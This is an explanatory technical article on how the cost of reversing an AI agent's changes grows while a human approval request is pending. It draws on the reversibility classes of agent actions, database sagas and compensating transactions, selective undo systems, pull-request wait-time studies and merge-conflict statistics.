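# How undo costs grow while an AI agent waits for human approval

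## What stays in place while an agent waits for approval

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file system, a database or a payment service, to work through a task in many steps. The people who run the agent put an approval gate in front of steps they consider too risky to take without human approval. The agent proposes the step, and the software holds it until a person answers yes or no. The approval wait is the time between the request and the answer, which can last from a few seconds to several months.

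A gate holds back one step, but it doesn't affect the steps before it. By the time an agent asks for permission, it has often already edited files, reserved rooms or rewritten records. A pending change is one that the agent has made, or partly made, and that stays if the human approves but has to be reversed if the human refuses. The undo cost, C(t), is everything the reversal takes when a refusal arrives after a wait of length t, including any damage to work that other people have since based on the change. Whether C(t) stays flat or rises depends on the kind of change and on who else can reach it.

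### How an approval gate works

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on its cloud platform, describes one way to pause an agent for approval. The model writes a short program that calls outside services, and the developer marks certain calls as needing approval, such as one that opens a new issue (a bug report or task) on GitHub, the code-hosting site. When the program reaches a marked call, the platform records the method and its arguments and stops before making the call. A person then approves or rejects it. On approval, the platform runs the same program again from the top. It reads the results of earlier calls from a log instead of repeating them, executes the approved call, and continues.

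Every call in the log took effect before anyone had a say, so the log shows which changes are already in place during the wait. Suppose the program had relabelled thirty existing issues before it tried to open a new one. The new labels are live throughout the wait, and they remain if the new issue is rejected. The guide describes no automatic reversal of completed calls. It advises developers to "provide fallback behavior" for refusals, so whoever built the agent has to handle the reversal.

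How much there is to undo depends largely on which steps run before the approval gate. In another of Cloudflare's examples, an expense claim, the only earlier step is a check that the amount is greater than zero, so a manager could reject the claim after a year and there would be nothing to reverse. But Cloudflare also advises developers to ask for confirmation only where a step has "meaningful consequences (payments, emails, data changes)". That is sensible, since few people will read forty prompts an hour carefully, but it means that all other steps run without approval. A step is often left ungated because it looks easy to undo at the time, though it may be harder to undo if the answer comes three weeks later.

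Pending changes can also pile up after the agent asks for approval. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, has a function that pauses the agent until a person responds. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue instead that the agent should keep working while the user watches and can step in at any moment. They had in mind users who change their minds halfway through a task, but an agent that continues with work it may do without permission while it waits for approval is in much the same position. It keeps adding to the pending change, so there is more to reverse by the time the answer comes, and C(t) grows even if nobody else touches anything.

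### What the agent knows and what it has changed

Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into two layers. The epistemic state is what the agent knows: the text in its context, the beliefs it has formed, the information it has gathered. The world state consists of the changes that its actions have made outside it. Undoing the epistemic part is always possible, since the software can cut the context off at an earlier point and the model continues from there as if the rest had never happened. The world state is another matter. No planner, however good, can unsend an email. Zhai and colleagues therefore sort actions by what it takes to reverse their effect on the world:

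- **Idempotent** actions leave the world as it was, for example reading a file or querying a database. (The usual meaning in computing is broader, and covers any action whose repetition changes nothing further.)
- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse. Deleting a newly created file puts everything back.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a further action brings about an acceptable state. One can cancel a booked ticket and pay the fee, or send a correction after a mistaken email.
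- **Irreversible** actions have no remedy, or only one at a prohibitive price. A settled financial transaction is their example, along with the deletion of unique data that nobody backed up.

Under these definitions, carrying out a refusal has no undo cost for idempotent actions, usually a small one for reversible actions, and always some cost for compensable ones. If the record contains an irreversible action, nobody can carry out the refusal in full. Zhai and colleagues stress that these costs come from the actions themselves, so a more capable model does not lower them. Their algorithm avoids reversing more than necessary. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, goes back to the point just before it, and keeps everything earlier. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 on invented tasks such as planning an event or arranging a trip, this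 gave results about as good as starting over and discarded roughly one-fifteenth as many finished steps.

Their account leaves out time, so an action keeps its initial class, and compensating for it costs the same whether the user steps in a minute or a month later. The tools in the experiment were simulations, so nobody else was using the files or competing for the rooms. In practice, both the class and the cost can change while the agent waits. A hotel booking with free cancellation until Friday is compensable at no cost on Thursday, but on Saturday compensating for it costs the price of a night. Once the date of the stay has passed, the booking is irreversible. The four classes still describe a pending change well at a given moment, but each classification needs a date.

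### Private and shared state, rollback and compensation

Who can reach a change matters as much as its class. Private state is visible only to the agent and its reviewer. In software, this is usually a draft on a separate branch, a parallel copy of the code where edits don't affect the main version. Shared state is anything that other people and systems can read or alter. If an agent rewrites ten thousand addresses in a live customer database and then asks for approval, the billing system could print the new addresses on that evening's invoices and a clerk could correct a mistake by hand before the reviewer opens the request.

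An action can be undone by rollback or compensation. Rollback returns a system to a recorded earlier state. For the draft, this means deleting the branch or resetting it to its last saved version. For the database, it means restoring the old addresses from a backup or a log, but a plain restore erases the clerk's correction along with the agent's errors. Compensation is a new action that offsets the earlier one without erasing the fact that it happened, such as cancelling a hotel booking. The hotel has a record of both the booking and the cancellation, may keep a fee, and could not sell the room to anyone else while the booking stood.

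Database researchers faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. A database transaction is a group of operations that take effect together or not at all, and other users see none of it until the whole group is complete. This works well for a bank transfer lasting milliseconds, but a process that runs for hours would lock its records for hours and hold up everyone else who needs them. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a process into a sequence of short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, which they called a saga. Each transaction commits (becomes permanent and visible) as soon as it finishes, and each has a compensating step, such as U₁ for T₁. If the process fails after Tⱼ, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order, from Uⱼ back to U₁. For example, if a travel agency books a flight and then a hotel but can't find a hire car, it cancels the hotel,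 then the flight.

Zhai and colleagues note that their classes mirror this pattern, which also closely fits approval gates. An agent waiting at a gate is a saga that has stopped in the middle. The steps up to Tⱼ have committed, and the person's answer determines whether Tⱼ₊₁ or Uⱼ comes next. Garcia-Molina and Salem's design keeps locks short, but it lets the rest of the world see and use the half-finished work. In a saga that runs without stopping, this exposure lasts only as long as the computation, but an approval gate prolongs it for as long as a person takes to reply.

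### Undo cost and delay cost

Waiting also creates more familiar delay costs. A feature ships late, a customer goes without a refund, or a developer returns to a task and has forgotten what it was about. These costs are easy to confuse with undo cost because both can grow with the wait. But delay costs arise whether the person says yes or no, since the work was late either way, while undo cost arises only if the person says no.

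A refusal also wastes the effort spent on the work it discards. Zhai and colleagues measure this loss as the number of abandoned steps and count it alongside the cost of compensation. If the agent pauses at the gate, the loss stays the same however long the wait, so it adds nothing to the growth of C(t).

When a draft is private, a long wait for approval can cause problems without raising the undo cost at all. Suppose an agent drafts a new chapter of a manual on a branch that only its reviewer can see, and the reviewer goes on leave and answers after six weeks. The delay may have done harm if the manual was due at the printer in the meantime, but undoing the work still only requires deleting the branch, as it did on the first day.

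An agent might change the prices in a live web shop and then ask the sales manager to confirm them. If the new prices are right, a late approval does no harm, because they are already in force. If they are wrong, every further sale adds an order that someone has to correct or refund. The delay cost is near zero, but the undo cost rises by the hour. Delay cost is usually what makes people chase an answer, so presumably nobody chases one when the change is already in effect and no one is stuck waiting.

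### How long approval waits last

Cloudflare lists a typical wait of minutes when an outside tool asks the user for information during a call, and of "months or years" when a developer builds the approval step into a stored workflow. Such a workflow can wait without keeping the agent running, so there is little technical reason to end the wait. The sample code sends a reminder after four hours, escalates to a manager after twenty-four, and times out after seven days. These values are examples, and a developer could set the timeout to thirty minutes instead. These figures show how long a wait can last on one platform, but they don't measure how long people take to respond.

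The best measurements come from pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, submitted from a branch, which the project's maintainers either merge into the main version or close. It is fairly similar to an approval gate because the change is on hold until the maintainers decide. Agents now submit very large numbers of pull requests, and GitHub records when each one is opened and closed.

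Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, and Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, both used a public collection called AIDev. Its curated part holds 33,596 requests by five coding agents in 2,807 popular repositories (a repository holds one project's code). Because the two studies share this source, their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed a different set of public projects into early 2026. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) covers only changes meant to make programs run faster. For longer waits, *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) has figures from vLLM and SGLang, two projects that build software for running language models. These figures cover all merged requests, by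 people or agents, in the third period the study compares.

| Study | Requests timed | Median | Long end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nachuma and Zibran | OpenAI Codex, merged or closed | under 1 hour | mean about 19 hours |
| Nachuma and Zibran | Devin, merged or closed | 9 hours | mean above 80 hours |
| Nachuma and Zibran | GitHub Copilot, merged or closed | 13 hours | mean above 80 hours |
| Russo | Merged, with at least one review or comment | 2.2 hours | not given |
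| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged agent requests, May 2025 | about 20 minutes | not given |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged agent requests, early 2026 | 2 to 3 hours | not given |
| *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* | Merged agent requests on performance | about 2 minutes | not given |
| *Engineering Signals* | All merged requests, vLLM | 1.04 days | slowest tenth above 16.8 days |
| *Engineering Signals* | All merged requests, SGLang | 0.62 days | slowest tenth above 14.3 days |

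The very short medians should be given little weight. Russo found that merge times form two clusters, with 57.7% of the merged agent requests going through within six minutes of opening. Among those that drew no review or comment, the share was 80%. Some of these may be small changes that a maintainer read and accepted immediately, but many were probably merged straight away by a bot or by the developer who had launched the agent, with no real wait for approval. The 2.2 hours for requests that drew some reaction is closer to the time a person takes to answer, though it also includes reactions from bots. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), AI agents alone had reviewed 57.63% of the agent-written requests that received any review, and humans alone had reviewed 8.08%. A maintainer can, however, read a change without leaving any record of it.

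Waits seem to be getting longer. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues followed, the median wait rose from minutes to hours, while the share of merged agent requests without any human review fell from over half to roughly 12%. The most obvious explanation is that people began reviewing what they merged, which takes time, although Agarwal and colleagues warn that such traces show what is changing but not why. Reviewers' workload may also play a part. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose management wanted to double output with AI, and found that each reviewer there came to handle about twice as many requests. Much of the human review that remained was approval without comment. A reviewer with twice as many requests has to answer later or read less, and a quick approval from someone who has barely read the request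 is not much better than a slow one.

Slow cases matter more for undo cost than the median wait, because a pending change answered within two hours has had little time to spread. The mean waits for Devin and Copilot are far above their medians, which happens when a minority of requests wait many days. In vLLM, one in ten merged requests took more than two weeks. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes three requests by Codex in a single project. A narrow change to the test configuration merged within about a day. A broad change took two weeks and several rounds of revision. The third stayed open for about five weeks before the developer closed it because the work was incomplete.

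A repository's past waiting times are a better guide to how long a pending change will stand than any of the medians in the table. Russo attributes about two-fifths of the variation in agent requests' waiting times to differences between repositories, even after allowing for the agent, the size of the change and other visible features. Where waits run to several hours, agent requests typically take about 2.8 times as long in a repository that is one standard deviation slower than average.

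Merge times are an imperfect proxy for approval waits, mainly because they leave out requests that had not merged, including some that nobody answered. Of the agent requests that Nachuma and Zibran examined, 71.5% had merged, 21.6% had closed without a merge, and 6.9%, more than 2,300 requests, were still open when the data collection ended. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, found that 8.9% of the 8,106 bug fixes in the same collection were still open, as were 21.8% of Copilot's. They also read 326 of the fixes that had closed without a merge. An automatic rule had closed 9.2% of these after a period without activity, and in another 4.6% no reviewer ever engaged, although the agent had asked for a review. Inactivity accounted for 27 of the 50 Devin closures in the sample.

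The published waiting times are almost certainly too short because they leave out requests that were still open. AIDev's record of agent requests ends less than four hours after the last one was opened, so the newest had hardly any time to receive an answer. The usual statistical remedy is a survival model, which would count an unfinished wait as lasting at least as long as it has so far. Russo did not fit one and says his results do not describe the longest waits. Better statistics would not fix another problem, which is that undo cost arises only when a request is refused, and merged requests were all approved. Nachuma and Zibran's times are more useful here because they include closures, but their paper does not report the times for closures separately.

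The time to merge also includes the hours that the agent or its developer spends on revisions between rounds of review, so a single figure may cover several approval waits and the work in between. A pull request is also about the safest place an agent can leave a change, because the main version of the program does not use the branch until the merge, even if anyone can read it on a public site. The studies therefore provide realistic values for t, from minutes to several weeks, but none of them measured C(t). They also did not time the people who approve payments, bookings or edits to live data, where a pending change is most likely to sit in shared state.

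## Later work built on the pending change

Suppose an agent raises a supplier's unit price from €40 to €50 in a company's live purchasing database, then asks the purchasing manager whether the new price is right. If the manager says no within a minute, someone types 40 back in and nothing else needs fixing. By the next morning, the ordering program has used the new price to calculate a €5,000 order for a hundred units, the weekly budget report has included that order in its total, and a clerk has corrected the supplier's phone number in the same row. Typing 40 back in now leaves the order and the budget wrong. Restoring last night's copy of the database removes both errors, but it also erases the clerk's correction and everything else entered overnight.

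The order and the budget report are dependents of the pending change. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) call a database transaction T "externalized" once another transaction has read its updates. The transactions that read them are T's dependents. Before T is externalized, undoing it affects no other transaction. Afterwards, a system can either undo the dependents too, which database researchers call a cascading abort, or compensate for T and leave the dependents' effects in place. The paper gives rules for compensating, which works well when the dependents would have done much the same without the change. If an agent credits €100 to the wrong account and the owner then pays in €30, subtracting €100 corrects the balance and keeps the €30. Compensating works badly if a loan officer has meanwhile seen the inflated balance and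 approved a loan.

The clerk's correction is not a dependent, since a phone number doesn't rely on a price. A careless undo destroys it all the same.

### When an undo erases someone else's work

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this problem with tools that AI agents use. They start from five classes of action:

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
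| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call leaves outside state unchanged | Act alone |
| R1 | Restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | An offsetting step whose cost is limited and can be known in advance | Ask, unless an agreed allowance covers the cost |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
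| R4 | Irreversible | No recovery exists, as with disclosure or unrecoverable destruction | Never act alone |

Apart from R3, these roughly match the four classes of Zhai and colleagues. R1 has the strictest conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The last condition can fail during an approval wait. An agent that follows the suggested policy makes R1 changes without asking, so they may already be in place when it stops to get approval for something riskier. If a customer then reads one of the changed records, that change no longer qualifies as R1.

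The number of real tools that belong in R1 is uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools from 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software, and put only 31 in R1. When Sufi reviewed those 31, he kept one in R1 and raised the other 30 to a higher class. His review was not independent, because he is a co-author and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. But the disagreements were partly about who might have observed a change and who could reverse it, which shows how much the R1 label depends on assumptions about other people.

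In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiment, an agent edited a text file after the test program had saved a copy. Then a simulated colleague edited a different paragraph, edited the same line as the agent, or did nothing. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. The simplest restores the whole saved copy, whatever has happened since. A guarded version does so only if the file is still exactly as the agent left it. A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to work out which changes are the agent's, and reverses only those. They tested each combination of colleague behavior and removal method on four versions of the file, which differed in character set and line endings.

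| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored, 4 of 4 | Original restored, 4 of 4 | Original restored, 4 of 4 |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's edit erased, 4 of 4 | Undo deferred, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept, 4 of 4 |
| Colleague edits the same line | Colleague's edit erased, 4 of 4 | Undo deferred, 4 of 4 | Undo deferred, 4 of 4 |

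These are 36 of the study's 48 observations. In the other 12, the system had no saved copy, so it withheld the agent's edit.

Deferring keeps both the colleague's work and the agent's edit, so a person has to sort them out. A single later edit to the same line therefore turned an automatic undo into a manual one. Research on merging code has much better data on how often two people's edits collide in this way.

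Waghmare and Sufi also ran 16 scenarios, twice each, with six tools for Git and SQLite. Git, a version-control system, stores each saved change as a commit, and the newest commit on a branch is the branch's tip. In one scenario, the agent made a commit, a contributor added another on top, and the standard undo moved the tip back by one. In both runs, this removed the contributor's commit from the branch instead of the agent's. The contributor's file stayed on disk, so the work was not lost.

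In SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. The undo deleted the table along with the new row, again in both runs. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so an automatic check against the starting state would have passed. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test of any undo has to check both whether the mistake is gone and whether later legitimate work survives.

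A more careful undo did better in SQLite. After the agent changed a value in one row, the test program restored the old value only if the row still held the agent's value. This worked in both runs where someone had edited a different row, and it preserved that person's edit. Where someone had edited the same row, the undo left the later value in place.

Some undo commands didn't restore everything even when nobody else was involved. If the agent committed while Git was halfway through merging two branches, the documented undo brought back the files but lost Git's record of the unfinished merge. This loss is part of C(0), the undo cost with no wait.

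These results all come from synthetic files and databases, in scenarios that Waghmare and Sufi chose to test particular claims, so the counts do not show how often an undo goes wrong in practice. The four file versions are so similar that "4 of 4" is close to one result repeated four times. The edits came one after another, so the experiments did not cover someone saving a change while the undo is running. They also did not test what happens when a saved copy reaches the end of its retention period. They compared cases with no later edit to cases with one, and did not vary the length of the wait, so they show that later work can break an undo but not the rate at which this happens.

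### Selective undo, step by step

In the file experiment there was one later edit to protect. The price in the purchasing database is harder to undo because the order used the price and the budget report used the order. Selective undo is a method for removing a change along with its consequences while leaving everything else alone. Researchers developed it mainly to clean up after intruders. An intruder's change, like an agent's pending change, stands for some time while other people work on top of it, and then someone wants it gone. For the price, selective undo goes like this:

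1. Mark what the agent wrote, in this case one price.
2. Find everything that read a marked value. In the terms of Liu, Jing and colleagues, in *The Design and Implementation of a Self-Healing Database System*, a transaction that did so is directly affected. The ordering program's transaction is one.
3. Follow those readers onward. The order total is now suspect, so the budget report, which read it, is indirectly affected. The search ends when no further transaction has passed the error on.
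4. Put every affected value back to its last good version. The price returns to €40, the order disappears, and the budget total drops to what it was.
5. Redo the legitimate work. The ordering program runs again with the correct price and writes a total of €4,000, and the budget report adds up the new figures.

The clerk's phone number is kept because it never enters the search. After a break-in, security staff often have to work out where the intrusion began, and a mistake there spoils every later step. This first step is much easier with an approval gate, because the log already lists the agent's calls.

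Liu and colleagues' prototype, ITDB, carries out steps 2 to 4 while other users keep working. It cleans an affected record by restoring its last undamaged value, so someone would have to enter the hundred-unit order again. In *Rewriting histories*, Liu, Ammann and Jajodia (2000) had already shown how to save some of that work. Their algorithm rewrites the transaction history so that all the unaffected transactions come first, then searches the rest for affected ones whose results it can keep. They show that this saves more good transactions than relying on the dependency graph alone.

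How much work an undo discards depends heavily on how finely the system tracks reads and writes. If it tracks only whole rows, the clerk's edit to the phone number counts as a further change to the agent's row, whereas tracking columns keeps the phone number separate from the price. *Ultraverse* (2022) describes a system that tracks both rows and columns. In one test on a benchmark database of employment records, the system removed 102 malformed transactions. It skipped three types of later transaction because they never touched the column in question, and replayed only those of the rest that concerned the same employees.

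A program can read changed data and still produce the same result. Retro, a recovery system for Linux computers, relies on this. Kim, Wang and colleagues introduced Retro in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, and Kim (2014) gives the fullest account in *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history*. The system records every request that programs make to the operating system. To repair an intrusion, it rolls back the affected files and reruns the legitimate programs that used them, skipping any whose inputs would be the same as before. Suppose an intruder adds an account to the password file and a legitimate user, Alice, then logs in. Her login reads only her own entry in the file, which the intruder didn't change, so Retro can leave her session alone.

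This check can greatly reduce the amount of repair. In one attack that Kim recorded on a decoy server, the intruder had changed the administrator's password. Retro had to repair 7 processes, functions and files with the check and 724 without it. In a staged attack that combined a new account with a tampered program, it had to repair 190 with the check and 874 without it. In another staged attack, the intruder had replaced the program that handles remote logins, so every later session depended on the change, and Retro had to repair 880 items with or without the check. An estimate of C(t) that counts everything that has read the pending change could therefore be far too high or about right, depending on what the readers did with it.

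### Readers that a log can't rerun

Step 5 works for programs, which can be rerun on request, but less well for people and outside companies. With the tampered login program, Retro could not repeat the remote users' half of each session, so it prompted the administrator to redo every session by hand. Kim concedes that this would be impractical on a real system. If a repair changes what a user would have seen on the screen, Retro emails the user a list of the differences.

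Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, dealt with the same problem in an email server. Their system lets an administrator rewind the whole server to an earlier state, repair it, and replay everything users did in the meantime. A repaired spam filter might, for example, remove a message that a user has already read. The system can't undo the reading, so it leaves a note in the mailbox explaining the change. If a user read and deleted a message whose text the repair then changed, the system cancels the deletion and tells the user, who may now want to decide differently.

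Bounced mail is the clearest example of how a late repair can do harm once someone has read the original result. If a misconfigured server rejects a message, Brown and Patterson's system immediately tells the sender that delivery has failed but that the server will keep trying, typically for four hours. If an administrator fixes the configuration in that time, the message can still be delivered normally. Once the final rejection has gone out, the system refuses to deliver the message during a replay, because the sender may have acted on the rejection, perhaps by telephoning instead, and late delivery could then do harm.

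Later work is even harder to undo when there is no record that it depended on the change. The agent's log lists its own calls but not who used the results. Databases routinely log what transactions write but seldom what they read, and no log shows that a manager cancelled a hire after looking at the budget report. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey of agent systems, suggests combining the dependencies an agent declares with the accesses the system observes, and rechecking more widely where the effects are uncertain. It cites an older database algorithm, Delete and Rederive, which first deletes everything that might be affected and then restores whatever still has support from other data. In the price example, a cautious system would withdraw every order from that supplier and then reinstate those that had used a different price. This is safer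 than missing an affected order, but it raises the undo cost for people whose orders were never wrong.

### Measurements of damage against delay

To measure directly how damage grows with the wait, researchers could make the same change many times, undo it after a different delay each time, and plot the damage against the delay. Liu and colleagues discuss a closely related problem, the spread of damage before anyone detects an attack, which they regard as probably the hardest problem in building a database that repairs itself. A commercial database at the time could process over a thousand transactions a second in benchmark tests, while detecting an attack took seconds or minutes. At that speed, seven million transactions could run during a two-hour wait, though few business databases are ever that busy.

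They also explain why starting a repair late makes it slower. A longer delay leaves the system a longer log to search for affected transactions, and the error can spread to new transactions during the search. New work can even damage records that the system has just repaired. The undo cost can therefore keep rising after the human refuses the change.

Liu and colleagues tested ITDB on a table of 10,000 records, with one bad transaction at a time. With large transactions, each making 15 reads and 10 writes, about 15 out of 200 transactions were affected. This single result doesn't show how the number grows over time, and the researchers had set how strongly each transaction depended on the one before. They deliberately excluded detection delay by measuring repair time from the moment of detection, and left the effect of that delay to future work.

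Kim's speed test examines a different factor, the amount of unrelated work in Retro's records. An intruder added a line to a log file, and a legitimate program later modified the same file. The repair took 0.3 seconds when the records held nothing else, and 4.7 seconds when the same attack happened during a large software build that made the records about 10,000 times as big. Repair time therefore depended mostly on how many items the attack had affected and only slightly on the amount of unrelated work. If that holds for agents, a pending change that nobody uses should stay quick to undo even on a busy system, provided the system has kept a detailed record. Kim did not vary the delay before repair, and he assumes that someone notices far-reaching attacks promptly. Otherwise, he warns, Retro would have to rerun large parts of the system and ask people to settle many conflicts.

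Retro's detailed record-keeping slowed programs by 35 to 127 percent and produced between 4 and 150 gigabytes of logs a day. At 150 gigabytes a day, a two-terabyte disk fills up in about two weeks, and the system then has to discard its oldest entries. Most companies don't run anything like Retro, so they have to use cruder methods, and the work these require depends on everything that happened since the change.

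Brown and Patterson's system undoes a change by replaying the operations that came after it. At peak load for 10,000 simulated users, their server received 6.7 operations a second and could replay 8.8, about 1.3 times as fast. At that rate, undoing one setting would take more than 18 hours after a full day of peak traffic, and more than five days after a week. They attribute most of the slowness to opening and closing a connection for each operation, so better engineering would help, and lighter traffic replayed much faster. But replay time still grows in proportion to the traffic since the change, even if none of that traffic involved the setting.

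Restoring a backup without any replay is cruder still. In 2011, intruders broke into kernel.org, the site that distributes the Linux kernel. By Kim's account, administrators noticed after 17 days, by which time the attack had spread to several servers. They reinstalled every suspect server and restored the last backup from before the break-in, losing all data added since. The site was offline for more than a month. The administrators would presumably have lost far less data and time if they had discovered the break-in on the first day, though this is one incident, and nobody can say how much of the loss came from the delay.

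### Linear and compounding growth

Without measurements, we can still calculate how the number of affected records would grow under simple assumptions. Suppose an agent changes D₀ records and each gains r new dependents a day. If the dependents gain none of their own, the number of affected records after t days is D₀(1 + rt), which grows linearly. If each dependent also gains r dependents a day, the number is D₀(1 + r)ᵗ, which grows exponentially.

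If ten records are changed and each gains 0.2 new dependents a day, linear growth gives 10 × (1 + 0.2 × 7) = 24 affected records after a week. Compounding growth gives 10 × 1.2⁷, or about 36. The last column of the table assumes compounding growth with a limit of 50 affected records, including the original ten.

| Days waited | Only the originals spread | Dependents spread too | Dependents spread, limit of 50 |
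|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 7 | 24 | 36 | 25 |
| 14 | 38 | 128 | 40 |
| 30 | 70 | 2,374 | 50 |

The two assumptions give nearly the same total for waits of a few hours, which are typical of code review. After two hours, the total is still just over ten under either one. For the minority of requests that wait for weeks, the totals differ by a factor of three after two weeks and more than thirty after a month.

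Some kinds of dependents spread further than others. Usually nothing takes data from a web page that displays a product description, but a unit price feeds an order total, which feeds a budget, which may feed a forecast. The rate of 0.2 is invented for the example, and a real rate would not be constant. If an invoicing program runs every night, a change made at noon may have no dependents by 11 p.m. and several thousand by midnight.

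Growth levels off because a record can become affected only once. Early on, nearly every record that reads a wrong value was previously unaffected. Later, more and more of these records are already affected, and the total stops rising when no unaffected records remain. The last column multiplies each day's compounding growth by the share of the 50 records still unaffected, 1 − D/50. That share is 80 percent on the first day and about 20 percent after two weeks.

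A database designer can set this limit on purpose. *Design and Evaluation of A Data Partitioning-Based Intrusion Management Architecture* (2018) describes PIMS, a system that divides a database into groups of records so that damage in one group can't spread through the whole database. PIMS also briefly halts other transactions while it identifies what an attack has affected. This keeps the damage from spreading during the search but delays other users.

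The limit can also be lower than an estimate based on the number of readers, because some errors disappear without anyone undoing them. If the supplier sends a new price list and a program overwrites the agent's price without using the old value, later orders will be right whatever the manager decides. Orders placed before the overwrite still need correcting.

The undo cost can rise even when the number of affected records stays the same. Correcting fifty spreadsheet cells takes a few minutes, but if one of the fifty is a payment order, the bank may send the money on the twentieth day of the wait. The number of records that could be affected also varies greatly between systems. A small team's task list might have a few dozen possible dependents and reach that limit within days. A large company's customer table may be used by billing, shipping and marketing, so a pending change there could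 keep gaining dependents for longer than any reviewer is likely to take.

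## Elapsed time or activity: evidence from merging code

A wrong price that nobody uses for a month is as easy to correct as it was on the first day. The purchasing example counted new dependents per day, but the damage came from the programs and people who used the price. If that holds generally, an action could be harder to undo after a short wait on a busy system than after a long wait on a quiet one. The best data for checking this come from software projects, where researchers have replayed tens of thousands of merges and recorded how long each branch existed and how much work went into it.

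### Merge conflicts and Git's revert command

Git combines two branches with a three-way merge, the method that kept a colleague's paragraph intact in Waghmare and Sufi's file experiment. It compares each branch with the base, the last version the two branches share. If only one branch has changed a line, Git keeps that change. If both have changed the same line in different ways, Git stops and reports a merge conflict, and a person has to decide what the line should be.

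Git's revert command, which undoes an earlier commit, is a three-way merge. The base is the code as the unwanted commit left it, and Git merges the current code with the code from just before that commit. Suppose an agent changes a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, and a colleague later sets it to 90. The base has 60, the current code has 90 and the earlier code has 30. The current and earlier code both differ from the base on the same line, so Git reports a conflict. If the colleague had edited a different file instead, the revert would have restored the 30 and kept the colleague's edit. Git also reports a conflict if the agent's commit added a file that someone has since edited, because the revert would have to delete that person's work.

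The rate at which branches conflict is therefore a rough guide to how often later edits block an undo, but only for changes already in the main version. Most agent code waits for approval on an unmerged branch, and deleting that branch takes no effort even if it conflicts with every file in the project. Conflicts there make late approval more work, because someone has to resolve them before the merge. The figures below apply to undoing merged changes, such as when a person later objects to one of the many agent requests that merge within minutes of opening.

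Conflict rates also miss some of the damage, because the studies of merging count only textual conflicts, where edits overlap. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, distinguish these from build conflicts, where the combined code no longer compiles, and semantic conflicts, where it compiles but behaves wrongly. If an agent adds a function and a colleague calls it from another file, a revert removes the function without any textual conflict and leaves the program broken. Many dependents of a code change can break this way.

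### Duration and idle time in 73,504 merges

Dias, Borba and Barreto (2020), in *Understanding predictive factors for merge conflicts*, replayed 73,504 merges from 100 Ruby and 25 Python projects, all of them web applications. Conflicts occurred in 13.4% of the Ruby merges and 10.0% of the Python merges, but the rate in individual projects ranged from under 1% to over 54%. The study has two measures of time:

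- **Duration** is the number of days from the base to the last commit on a branch. Each merge joins two branches, so Dias and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two figures.
- **Conclusion delay** is the number of days between the last commit on one branch and the last commit on the other.

In their example, one branch ran for 10 days and the other for 15. The duration is √(10 × 15), or about 12.2 days, and the conclusion delay is 5 days.

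Conclusion delay is the closest measure here to the time finished work sits idle during an approval wait. If an agent finishes on the 10th and colleagues keep adding to the main version until the 15th, the conclusion delay is five days. The match is only approximate, because if nobody commits anything after the 10th, the delay is zero even if the merge doesn't happen until the end of the month. The measure also includes cases where commits to the main version stopped first.

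Dias and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a conflict when the other factors in the model stay the same. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and 2 means the odds double. They fitted several models with different combinations of factors, so most entries in the table are ranges. The Python figures come from their online appendix, also titled *Understanding Predictive Factors for Merge Conflicts*.

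| Factor | Odds ratio, Ruby | Odds ratio, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Number of commits | 3.53 to 3.55 | 2.16 to 2.17 |
| Number of changed files | 3.24 to 3.27 | 2.17 to 2.40 |
| Number of developers | 1.15 to 1.56 | 1.36 to 1.45 |
| Duration | 1.04 to 1.09 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Conclusion delay | 1.01, not significant | 0.85 to 0.98 |

Dias and colleagues converted the size and timing figures to z-scores before fitting the models, so each odds ratio applies to an increase of one standard deviation, not one day. Standard deviations tend to be large in this kind of data. Ruby merges, for example, averaged 9.5 commits with a standard deviation of 32.5. From the average Ruby conflict rate of 13.4%, an increase of one standard deviation in duration raises the rate to about 14%, while the same increase in commits raises it to about 35%. In Python, an increase of one standard deviation in duration raises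 the rate from 10% to about 12%. If one standard deviation of duration were 30 days, an extra week would multiply the odds in Ruby by between 1.01 and 1.02.

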